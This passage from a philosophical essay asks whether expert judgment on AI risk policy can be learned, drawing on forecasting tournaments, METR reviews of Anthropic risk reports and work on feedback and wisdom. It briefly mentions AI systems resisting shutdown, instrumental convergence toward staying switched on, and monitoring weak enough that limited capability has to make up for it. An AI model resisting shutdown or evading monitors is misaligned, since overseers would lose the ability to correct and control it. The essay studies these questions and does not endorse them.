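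To reach this verdict, the reviewers had to do more than check the eight claims one at a time. They had to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, and decide how far limited capability could make up for weak monitoring.

METR has faced the same problem with the risk that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion on that report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better access to evidence did not remove the need for judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment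 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes non-public evidence that the evaluators could read in several plausible ways, and says that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

These reviews show that even a mainly technical forecast can require a great deal of weighing. They don't show that outsiders with good general judgment could do that weighing, because METR's staff specialize in evaluating AI. The verdict is also only a forecast, so the official still has to decide whether a "low" risk is low enough.

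### How small a risk deserves action

She might learn this from risk management, and premise 2 would then be false. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price treats as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. A 5 per cent risk is 500,000 times that limit.

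Price argues convincingly that the official should not dismiss a warning merely because the disaster is unlikely. But his principle doesn't tell her whether to support the delay, because 4 per cent is also far above the limit. If she applied the limit strictly, she would have to stop AI training until the risk was almost nothing. She would then have to consider the risks of a long halt, which might, for instance, let a hostile government take the lead in AI. If that could be catastrophic too, the same low limit should apply to it.

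Price considers a related objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He also accepts that these probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and that they come from experts' qualitative assessments. Under his principle, the official must therefore still decide which experts and which numbers to believe.

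The official also has to decide which kind of mistake is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it doesn't miss a heart attack, while a criminal court acquits some guilty people so that it doesn't convict the innocent. A statistician can estimate how often each policy goes wrong, but the official must still judge whether an unnecessary two-year delay is more like sending a healthy patient for tests or more like convicting an innocent person, so premise 2 still stands.

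### The case for specialists

A defender of domain knowledge can accept all this and reply that the weighing is usually easy, since almost nobody wants a catastrophe. If the delay would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred, most people would probably support it, even though two million people would die as a result. If it would cut the chance by one in a million, it would save only 8,000 lives on average, and most people would probably reject it. The same values can lead to both answers, depending on how much the delay would reduce the risk. That is a fact about AI, so the people who know most about AI should be the best judges.

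The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Price describes, shows the danger of letting people with a broader view overrule specialists. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the shuttle's boosters, warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. The company's managers first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then "put their management hats on" and overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The managers may have thought they were weighing everything that mattered, including the schedule and their customer. An official who trusts a wise-sounding generalist over her own engineers could make the same mistake. Price notes, however, that expertise was unusually clear in this case, because the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. On AI, he finds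 major figures on both sides.

Field's survey offers some support for the idea that experts disagree about AI because some of them lack relevant knowledge. He asked 111 people with research or professional experience in AI how far they agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers differed a good deal between groups:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
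|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Present methods can produce AI that is better at research than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and others expect future AI to be more like an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Someone who has never considered this might assume that an off switch will always work, and a good briefing might change their mind.

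The survey is weak evidence that knowledge explains most of the disagreement. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. Concern might also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. And a person can know an idea well and still overrate it. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. The official would have to decide how to weigh knowledge of one field against knowledge of the other.

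Some answers also suggest that experts differ about more than facts. Field reports that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate them. Unless many people skipped one of the questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. They thought the risk deserved attention but was getting too much, which is partly a judgment about priorities.

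Specialist knowledge is probably most of what we need to judge extreme cases, where any sensible weighing leads to the same answer. It helps less in cases like the official's bill, where the answer depends on what "catastrophe" means or how much weight to give people not yet born. It cannot settle the dispute between her two colleagues about the end of office work.

### National security specialists and their priors

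Some people combine knowledge from many fields as part of their job. In *Who are the real AI experts?* (Marginal Revolution, May 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that national security specialists have relevant expertise because they face serious dangers all the time and have to develop a "synthetic understanding" of how to respond. They have also studied how destructive acts can spread through a society. Cowen had not seen large numbers of them resign to warn the public about AI, and suggested that they might be used to the idea that serious risks are always present.

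He has a good point about their training. An analyst who combines satellite pictures, guesses about a foreign leader and a sense of what a parliament will accept is doing work closer to the official's than a machine-learning researcher is. But their failure to resign is poor evidence about AI. Most of them had only had a few months to think about capable chatbots, and a worried security specialist might well have stayed in government to do something about it. They also mainly serve one goal, their country's safety. They would probably notice at once if the delay helped a rival, but might give too little weight to medicines that arrive late or to people abroad.

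Cowen also thinks people's views about AI usually rest on their priors, the general assumptions they hold before looking at specific evidence. His own are that decentralized societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived major technological upheavals before, that nations will always compete, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He says many critics of AI see society as more fragile and expect more from regulation. He then asks who the experts are in debating which set of priors is more realistic or useful.

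If Cowen is right about priors, better briefings would reduce disagreement among experts less than Field hopes. Someone who assumes that societies cope well with new technology could learn all about instrumental convergence and remain calm. Historians can say how societies coped with Cowen's examples, the printing press and electricity, and arms-control specialists can do the same for nuclear weapons. But an official can't learn from either field which of these technologies AI most resembles. An expert on that question would need something very like all-things-considered judgment, and Cowen does not show that national security specialists are any better at it than other people.

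### Whether the ability is just good reasoning

Another sceptic might accept all three premises but deny that the ability has anything special to do with wisdom. Perhaps people who judge AI well are simply intelligent, or have good habits of reasoning that they would apply equally well to tax policy.

Swoboda and colleagues use ordinary careful reasoning to examine the popular argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI causes now. They break the argument into premises, one of which is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in the year after 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have increased both investment and worry. Even if talk of risk had attracted the investment, some of that money could have paid for work on present harms. The official's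 staff could learn to analyze arguments this way without being wise.

Swartwood can accept much of this, since deliberation is one of his five abilities. The disagreement is about whether anything else is necessary. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem practically wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire. A brilliant graduate who finds the flaw in every argument about the licensing bill might never think to ask whether the new regulator could hire enough engineers at government salaries, which someone who had set up an agency would probably ask first.

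The Berlin tests give this reply some support, because intelligence explained little of the variation in wisdom scores. But the tests scored how people reasoned, and intelligence may still explain most of the difference between good and bad verdicts. A better test would take two groups of equal intelligence, only one of which had experience of making important public decisions, and give both the same briefing on AI. It would then compare their forecasts and the flaws they found in a proposed policy. If experience made no difference, the sceptic would have a strong case.

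If general reasoning is enough, AI systems that reason better than people should also give better advice about AI. Anthropic's risk report already includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. However well Claude reasons, the official would have good reason not to rely on such a review alone, because she is trying to find out, among other things, whether she can trust models like Claude.

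### Wisdom about one's own life and about civilization

Applying the word "wisdom" to decisions on this scale might also seem a mistake, because many of the standard examples involve a friend, a marriage or a career. A grandmother who settles every family quarrel could have no idea what to do about AI and still be wise.

Aristotle describes a similar view, saying that people use "practical wisdom" mainly for those who look after their own affairs, and think of politicians as busybodies. He replies that a person perhaps cannot do well without a household and a political community. He regards political wisdom and practical wisdom as the same state of mind, so he can treat lawmaking as one use of it. The official's vote also fits the ordinary definition, since deciding how to vote on the bill is part of deciding how to conduct herself.

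This reply shows that wisdom can apply to AI policy, but not that it works equally well there. A person uses the same eyesight to read a book and to spot a distant ship, and may be much better at one than the other. Aristotle's statesmen governed small cities, where they could know many of the people their decisions affected, and their cities had fought wars and passed laws before. The official's decision affects people in other countries and people who do not exist yet, and it has no close precedent, so someone wise about everything Pericles had to decide could still judge it badly.

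Perhaps the official needs only an adviser with a narrower kind of wisdom. Swartwood and Tiberius note that people sometimes call a doctor wise about medicine even if he is foolish in private life. Wisdom about technology policy alone would be enough for her if it covered the values at stake in the bill. She would then have little reason to consult people who were famous only for living well.

### Whether anybody has the ability

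Premise 3 is the least secure of the three. Estimates ranging from zero to 99 per cent cannot all be good guides to the same decision, so some informed people must be judging badly, but the others may not be judging well either. If a thousand people guess a three-digit number, one of them may get it right by luck. A learned ability would have to produce good judgments repeatedly, and the obvious place to look for evidence of that is the records of people who have forecast AI.

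The official's decision also depends on philosophical questions that those records can't answer. If she can't honestly say whether the risk is nearer 1 per cent or 10, should she pick a number anyway or look for a way to decide without one? How should she allow for effects of AI that nobody has thought of yet? If she half believes that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, should she give them half the weight? Her answers partly determine what would count as a disastrous mistake, so she can't test them by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. Someone who had predicted AI progress perfectly for ten years might never have thought about these questions.

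Philosophers have thought about how to weigh future people and vague probabilities, but they disagree, and their training doesn't obviously bring them closer to the right answers. The official can sometimes decide without those answers. A rule that companies must report serious accidents costs little and would help on almost any view of these questions. Part of the skill may be finding such measures and recognizing when a decision does depend on a philosophical question. The two-year delay seems to be such a decision, because its value changes so much with which people she counts.

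A more modest version of premise 3 is easier to believe. Some people would notice that the advisers mean different things by "catastrophe", or that the arms-control specialist's answer cancels the benefit the researcher expects. Others would miss these problems but could probably learn to notice them. An adviser who avoids such mistakes is useful, but avoiding them does not by itself make him reliably good at deciding what to do about AI. To become an expert, he would need practice on similar decisions and some way to find out which of his judgments were wrong.

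## Whether such a skill can be learned without feedback

People learn to judge well largely through feedback, meaning information about how good their earlier judgments were. A fire commander who sends his crew to the wrong part of a building usually finds out within minutes, but an official who votes the wrong way on an AI bill might not find out for ten years, if ever. If she can't get enough feedback, she may be unable to become an expert however long she serves.

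### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for studying its successes. Their research traditions are often regarded as opposed, but they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. First, the environment must be regular, with cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next or to what an action will achieve. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

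Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Fire obeys the same physics in every house, and the commander soon sees whether the water is working. Picking shares meets only part of the second, because an investor gets quick feedback from each day's new price but learns little from it. As the online chapter *Expertise* explains, share prices should already reflect whatever the public knows, so public information gives her few useful cues about future prices. If a share rises after she buys it, she may credit her hunch when she was only lucky. Larrick and Feiler argue more generally in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

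Long-range political forecasting is worse in both respects. The relevant cues change from one decade to the next, and by the time a forecaster learns the result, she has probably forgotten why she expected something else.

People can develop skill in uncertain environments that are regular enough to learn. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best way to play a hand still wins more often, and she plays thousands of them. With AI, the cues may not last. An evaluator might learn which test results came before trouble in one generation of models, then find that the same results mean something else in the next. There have also been few generations to learn from.

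The official may not notice that her intuition is unreliable. Kahneman and Klein warn that people without real skill do not recognize when they don't know something, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. She could feel as sure about where AI is heading as a fire commander does about a kitchen fire.

### Whether Swartwood's own model excludes AI futures

Swartwood accepts this limit, so he excludes historical forecasting from the areas where intuition becomes reliable. In a note to his 2013 article, he also excludes stockbroking and adds that in such areas a suitable algorithm or rule of thumb usually does better than unaided judgment, even that of supposed experts. Predicting AI's effects on the world over several decades is clearly closer to historical forecasting than to firefighting.

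The note covers only intuition, so the official might still be able to rely on the other four of Swartwood's five abilities. But Swartwood's third premise requires an expert to have all five. If nobody can develop reliable intuition about the long-run course of AI, nobody can be an expert on it by that definition. He could relax the definition, since he already allows the balance of abilities to differ between domains, but an expert with no reliable intuition would have much less in common with a fire commander.

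Deliberation may suffer from the lack of feedback too. Swartwood says that a chess expert who meets an unfamiliar position draws on her experience to find a good move. In his dissertation, he also applies the limit to experts' decisions in general, not only quick ones.

But the official's decision is only partly a long-range forecast. She also has to judge whether a new regulator could recruit enough staff, whether a minister will keep his promise and whether a clause leaves a loophole. She may have had twenty years of fairly good feedback on such matters. On Swartwood's model, she could therefore have expert intuition about much of the policy-making around AI, but not about where AI will eventually lead. She could easily carry her confidence about policy-making over to that long-range question.

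### Jacobson's objection

Better forecasts would not remove a deeper objection, which comes from Daniel Jacobson. Swartwood quotes his claim that wisdom "is not a plausible human skill" and devotes a chapter of his dissertation to answering it. Jacobson, who accepts the comparison with skill for single virtues such as kindness, doubts that people can learn to see what to do when kindness and honesty pull in different directions. In Swartwood's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

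1. Wisdom is an expert skill only if some people have a significant chance of developing it through practice and experience.
2. They have that chance only if they can get enough feedback on their all-things-considered decisions.
3. Nobody can get enough feedback on such decisions.
4. Wisdom is therefore not an expert skill.

Swartwood accepts the first two premises, so he has to reject the third, which is quite plausible. After a hard choice, people feel proud or guilty, and others praise or blame them. These reactions come quickly, but they reflect people's own standards and those of their society, which may be wrong. Swartwood compares relying on them to learning chess only from what the audience shouts. An official who votes for the licensing bill will be praised and blamed for it, but if her society cares too little about future people, these reactions will train her to care too little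 about them as well. Jacobson can argue this without being a relativist, because even if there is a correct answer about the bill, the official may have no way of learning to find it.

Swartwood argues that we can't show wisdom is learnable by pointing to people we already consider wise, since investors also thought they knew people who were good at picking shares. Where nobody can check decisions directly, we can show that apparent experts are real ones only by explaining how they got feedback. Swartwood also rejects the suggestion that a learner could ask wise people to correct her, because it assumes that such people exist. Unless she can already tell who is wise, she will find one only by luck.

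The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi suggests another source of feedback, our natural responses. Most people feel compassion for a child falling into a well, and perhaps they become wise by developing such responses. Swartwood objects that people who start with the same feelings extend them differently. One official may feel compassion for patients waiting for a new drug and another for the victims of a future disaster, and neither can tell from the feeling alone who is extending it correctly.

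Making one's judgments more consistent does not necessarily improve them. Swartwood imagines James, a well-raised young man who feels torn when people beg him for money. After years of working in the service industry, he comes to think that people in general should be more self-reliant. He no longer feels torn, and his views are more consistent, but he has learned nothing new about beggars. An official who worked closely with AI companies for ten years could lose her doubts about them in much the same way. Case-based critical reflection might not restore those doubts, because it starts from the judgments she now has.

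### Swartwood's reply

Swartwood concludes from these failures that a learner needs feedback she has reason to trust even when it conflicts with her views about what to do. He finds it in "procedural regularities", features of how people reach decisions that tend to make those decisions good or bad. A learner can discover that she reached a decision badly before she knows whether it was right.

Someone who has made a good decision should still endorse it after learning what caused it. If the official realizes that she read only reports she expected to agree with, or that she backed the bill because her colleagues assumed she would, she has a reason to reconsider. Deciding well also requires being able to imagine how a decision would affect other people. Experience can improve or corrupt a person's outlook. A loving relationship may teach someone how much people matter, while James could ask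 whether a few years of rude customers were a good reason to think less of beggars.

Swartwood then considers an objection to his reply, that our ideas about good procedure may be just as parochial as our ideas about what to do. In a society that predicted the success of marriages from the flight of birds, a conscientious person might try to improve her predictions by watching the birds more carefully. Swartwood replies that she could also think about what she wants from a method, decide that its predictions should hold up to repeated observation, and give up on the birds. Similarly, people can recognize that it is a mistake to look only for evidence that supports their views, without first agreeing on any particular decision. He admits that nobody can start from completely neutral standards, and that even good feedback may not make up for a bad upbringing.

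This reply shows that the official can get some feedback besides praise, blame and her own feelings, but it is less clear whether she can get enough. The person who watches birds finds a better method because some marriages last and others do not, while all-things-considered decisions have no equally plain results. Swartwood cites research showing that people acquire expertise most efficiently when they get feedback on how they decide. But in fields such as firefighting, trainers can learn which ways of deciding work because the results are also clear.

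The reply is still useful, because habits that mislead people in cases we can check will probably mislead them in other cases too. But feedback on procedure is better at exposing mistakes than at identifying the right answer. Two officials could both read widely, consider everyone affected and examine their own motives, and then vote differently on the bill. Swartwood himself says that such feedback does not produce wisdom on its own and that people also need to reflect on particular cases. The two officials might do that too and still disagree.

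### Tsai's reply

Tsai calls this the Feedback Objection and thinks the argument for it is less sound than it appears. Tsai questions whether every expert skill requires sufficient feedback, and whether wisdom lacks it. Critics may say that wisdom lacks sufficient feedback because living well is too broad or vague a goal, or because people disagree about what counts as living well.

He also argues that critics cannot accept virtue as a skill while rejecting wisdom because its goal is vague. Virtue can have the same ultimate goal as wisdom, a good life, so if the vagueness of that goal stops wisdom from being a skill, it should stop virtue too. This is awkward for Jacobson, who thinks that people can learn kindness as a skill. Jacobson could answer that kindness also has more immediate goals. Someone who tries to comfort a friend can see from the friend's face whether it worked, but nothing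 so obvious shows her how to weigh comfort against honesty.

Tsai's own theory makes the goal of wisdom less vague. Tsai holds that well-being consists in, or at least depends on, "overall attitude success", which means roughly that the things a person wants and values go well taken together. If so, people get much feedback on how they live. A father who takes a better-paid job and then rarely sees his children may know within months that he chose badly, even if he has no complete theory of the good life. Some feedback is also useful when the goal is disputed. Teachers disagree about what education is for, but a teacher whose pupils have learned nothing has failed on almost any view.

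Some skilled people also succeed at things they have never done before. Neil Armstrong landed on the moon on his first attempt in 1969, but he had practised in simulators and in a training craft on Earth, so he had received feedback on most of what the landing required. This suggests that a person can be skilled at a task that happens only once, as long as she can practise its parts and the parts fit together as she expects.

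### From one life to a single transition

Swartwood and Tsai mainly discuss how people learn to live well. People make thousands of decisions in their lives and survive most of their mistakes. But the transition to AI systems more capable than people may happen only once, and some mistakes in it might be impossible to undo.

Governments have sometimes learned quickly from failure. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy's government sought more varied advice and improved its use of intelligence, which probably helped it through the Cuban missile crisis a year later. This was the kind of feedback on procedure that Swartwood describes, but Kennedy got it because the first failure was humiliating and not final.

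Success would teach the official surprisingly little. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the probability that the first adviser was right rises only to

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.80} \approx 0.55$$

The first adviser would probably feel completely vindicated, but the evidence would barely favour him. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the second adviser, but it might leave nobody to learn from it.

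She could learn even less about the bill itself. Suppose again that the two-year delay cuts the risk from 5 to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about

$$(1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{(0.05-0.04)^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

transitions with the delay and another 6,700 without it. The official will see one.

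Swartwood's reply applies fairly well to this case, because the voter can examine how she reached her decision before she votes. But careful procedure will still leave some mistakes, many of which later experience would catch in ordinary life.

The idea that people can tell whether their lives are going well is harder to apply to AI. The father can feel that his new job was a mistake, but the official cannot feel what the bill does to billions of strangers, some not yet born. Practising the parts of a task separately is more promising, but the moon-landing simulators were useful because engineers already knew the moon's gravity and how the spacecraft would respond to its controls. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about a society with very advanced AI, so an official who did well in a simulated AI crisis might only have learned how its designers expected a crisis to go.

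### What the official could learn from

The official can nevertheless get four kinds of feedback that would improve parts of her judgment.

She can make short-term forecasts and check them. Before the vote, she might write down a 70 per cent chance that a certain company will release a new model by June, along with fifty similar predictions. If only half of the events she rated at 70 per cent happen, she is overconfident. She may also discover that she predicts governments better than laboratories, and so learn when to defer to someone else. These results are only weak evidence of how well she forecasts twenty years ahead, and they don't measure whether she gives future people enough weight.

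The effects of policies are slower to appear but closer to her decision. A year into the delay, she could see whether companies had moved their training runs abroad, how many engineers the regulator had hired and whether other governments had matched the delay. This would teach her how institutions respond to rules, but it is harder to learn whether a rule did any good. If serious accidents became rarer, the bill might be responsible, or the models might have improved anyway. She could compare countries with different rules, though they would differ in many other ways too.

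Historical cases offer more variety than any one career. The official could read what a government knew when it first licensed nuclear power stations or a new kind of drug, decide what she would have done, and only then read what happened. This might train her intuition. Swartwood quotes Kahneman's example of a young platoon commander who has never been in combat but grows tense when leading troops through a narrow ravine, because his instructors taught him that it is a good place for an ambush. But military instructors know from many battles where ambushes happen, while the official has to guess which episodes resemble AI. History also contains no disaster that killed everyone, so studying it could easily make her too confident that people will recover.

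Criticism of her reasons is the quickest of these sources, and the only one that bears directly on how she weighs things. A colleague might point out that she counted the patients who would get new medicines late but never asked how many could afford them. Another might ask whether she would accept her own argument for the bill if a rival country used it to justify a similar law. She could learn in an afternoon that she had contradicted herself or left someone out. But her critics may share her blind spots, and an eloquent critic can talk her out of a good decision. She would do better to consult people who disagree with one another and ask them for written objections before she says which way she is leaning.

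With all four, she could become considerably better at the factual parts of her job and at noticing gaps in her reasoning. But no result would show her whether she had given the right weight to a later cure or a smaller risk of disaster.

### When past experience runs out

Much of what people call wisdom is the stored result of trial and error. In Fiji, for example, a taboo keeps pregnant women from eating shark, which contains chemicals that increase the risk of birth defects. People followed the taboo without knowing about the chemicals. Proverbs, legal traditions and the habits of a good profession often work similarly. Someone who relies on them does not have to work out the answer from scratch, because other people have already tried the alternatives and suffered from their mistakes.

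Such stored results are most valuable when the world changes slowly. A new doctor who lacks experience can learn from the experience of older doctors, but the official has neither her own experience nor anyone else's to draw on, because nobody has tried the alternatives for very advanced AI. Some stored results may also mislead her. People have learned from earlier machines that workers who lose one kind of job eventually find another, but none of those machines could do nearly all the work that people do.

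The official could try to work out the answer from scratch, but that also depends on experience. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each turn would face 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, sequences if she looked just four moves ahead. She copes because she has learned from experience which moves to ignore. The official's problem is harder because she doesn't have a complete list of possible moves.

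A defender of the skill model can reply that deliberation and metacognition matter most where familiar patterns no longer apply. *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, a paper on how to make AI systems wiser, describes wisdom as helping people with intractable problems through strategies for managing the problem and metacognitive strategies for managing those strategies. The paper suggests that better metacognition would also make AI systems more robust in new environments. If so, it may well help officials handle unfamiliar situations too.

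The official would do this by recognizing that her problem is new and then asking which parts of it are familiar. Companies have competed in dangerous industries before, new regulators have run short of staff, and governments have suspected each other of cheating. She can reason from these parts to the problem as a whole. The years of experience that Aristotle thought wisdom requires could help her, even if she had never thought about AI.

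This is probably the best answer to the problem of novelty, but it is only partial. Each part of her reasoning might be sound and the whole still badly wrong, because AI might change how the parts interact. For example, a regulator that had always caught cheating companies by reading their records might fail when AI systems wrote the records, and nobody could give her feedback on that mistake until someone had made it.

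Metacognition can also affect which policy she chooses, because if she knows her judgment is untested, she has a reason to prefer policies that will teach her something while mistakes would still do little harm. She could propose a six-month delay with a fixed review date, and require companies to report serious accidents in the meantime. At the review, she would know whether companies had moved abroad and whether the regulator could do its job. But six months may be too short for safety research to achieve much, and if a dangerous system appeared soon afterwards, she would have given up the protection she wanted in exchange for those lessons. Deciding whether that exchange was worthwhile would again require judgment she had not been able to test.

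## What records of AI forecasts show about good judgment

Superforecasters have tested their judgment far more thoroughly than the official can test hers. They are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on many subjects, which most of them earned in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Forecasters there give a probability for an event and find out within a year or two whether it happened. This is fairly close to the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think expert intuition needs. Because superforecasters do well across subjects without specializing in any, they are the closest measured example of general good judgment, and researchers have asked them about AI.

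### What forecasting skill leaves out

A superforecaster could still be unwise, because her record of forecasts doesn't show how well she judges whether it would be good for most office work to end, or whether to support a licensing bill. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call forecasts one input to a decision. The person deciding also brings values, options and a tolerance for risk, so a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and choose differently. Sarma and colleagues add that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 per cent chance of some event about whether her own action would change that chance.

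Forecasting skill has been proven only over horizons of about two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. It was also unclear beforehand whether superforecasters would do better on AI than people who study it. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

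### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, they forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made forecasts alone in the first of four stages, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again.

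Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered both questions. Thirty AI experts answered the question about catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
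|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also disagreed about other dangers, but the gap in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. Participants with lower estimates argued, among other things, that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by reaching them. Those with higher estimates replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it might need to succeed only once.

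Debate did little to narrow forecasters' disagreements about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon than if participants were patiently weighing the evidence. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about AI.

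Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more ordinary explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated questions. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on these risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. AI researchers in general may therefore be less worried than these experts were.

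The organizers could not wait until 2100 to score long-range forecasts, so they rewarded them using a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted the other participants' forecasts and earned more for predicting them accurately. Superforecasters were better at this, and within both groups the most accurate predictors gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew through forecasting. Another weakness of the method is that if everyone errs in the same direction, the person who predicts the shared error most accurately gets the highest score.

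### Eight weeks of better debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more conversation. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two sides read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

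By the end of the debate, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

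The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. The institute's example of a fairly good crux is an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. A worried forecaster now at 25 per cent would drop to 6.2 per cent if it happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it did not. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR's tests would find, before 2030, that AI systems could act autonomously in ways such as resisting attempts to shut them down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent.

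Much of the remaining disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Tyler Cowen's claim that views about AI rest on priors fits these 22 people quite well. The groups' forecasts were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent, over the next thousand years and with a broader definition of disaster that included severe and lasting unhappiness.

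They may also have disagreed less about what to do than about what would happen. Several sceptics called a 1 per cent risk high, and one thought policy should be the same whether the chance that most people die is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Similarly, superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but Hadshar and the institute report that they would give AI the largest share of an extra 10,000 dollars to be divided among the risks, possibly because they thought AI risk was underfunded.

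This can happen with the official's bill. Suppose, as before, that the delay removes a fifth of the risk, whatever its size, and that two million people die because medicines arrive late. If the chance of extinction is 3 per cent, the delay saves on average 48 million of the eight billion people now alive. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, it saves about 6 million. If she simply counts expected deaths, she should support the bill on either forecast, even though they differ eightfold. If she thinks near-certain deaths should count for much more than a small chance of preventing others, she might oppose it on either.

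### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

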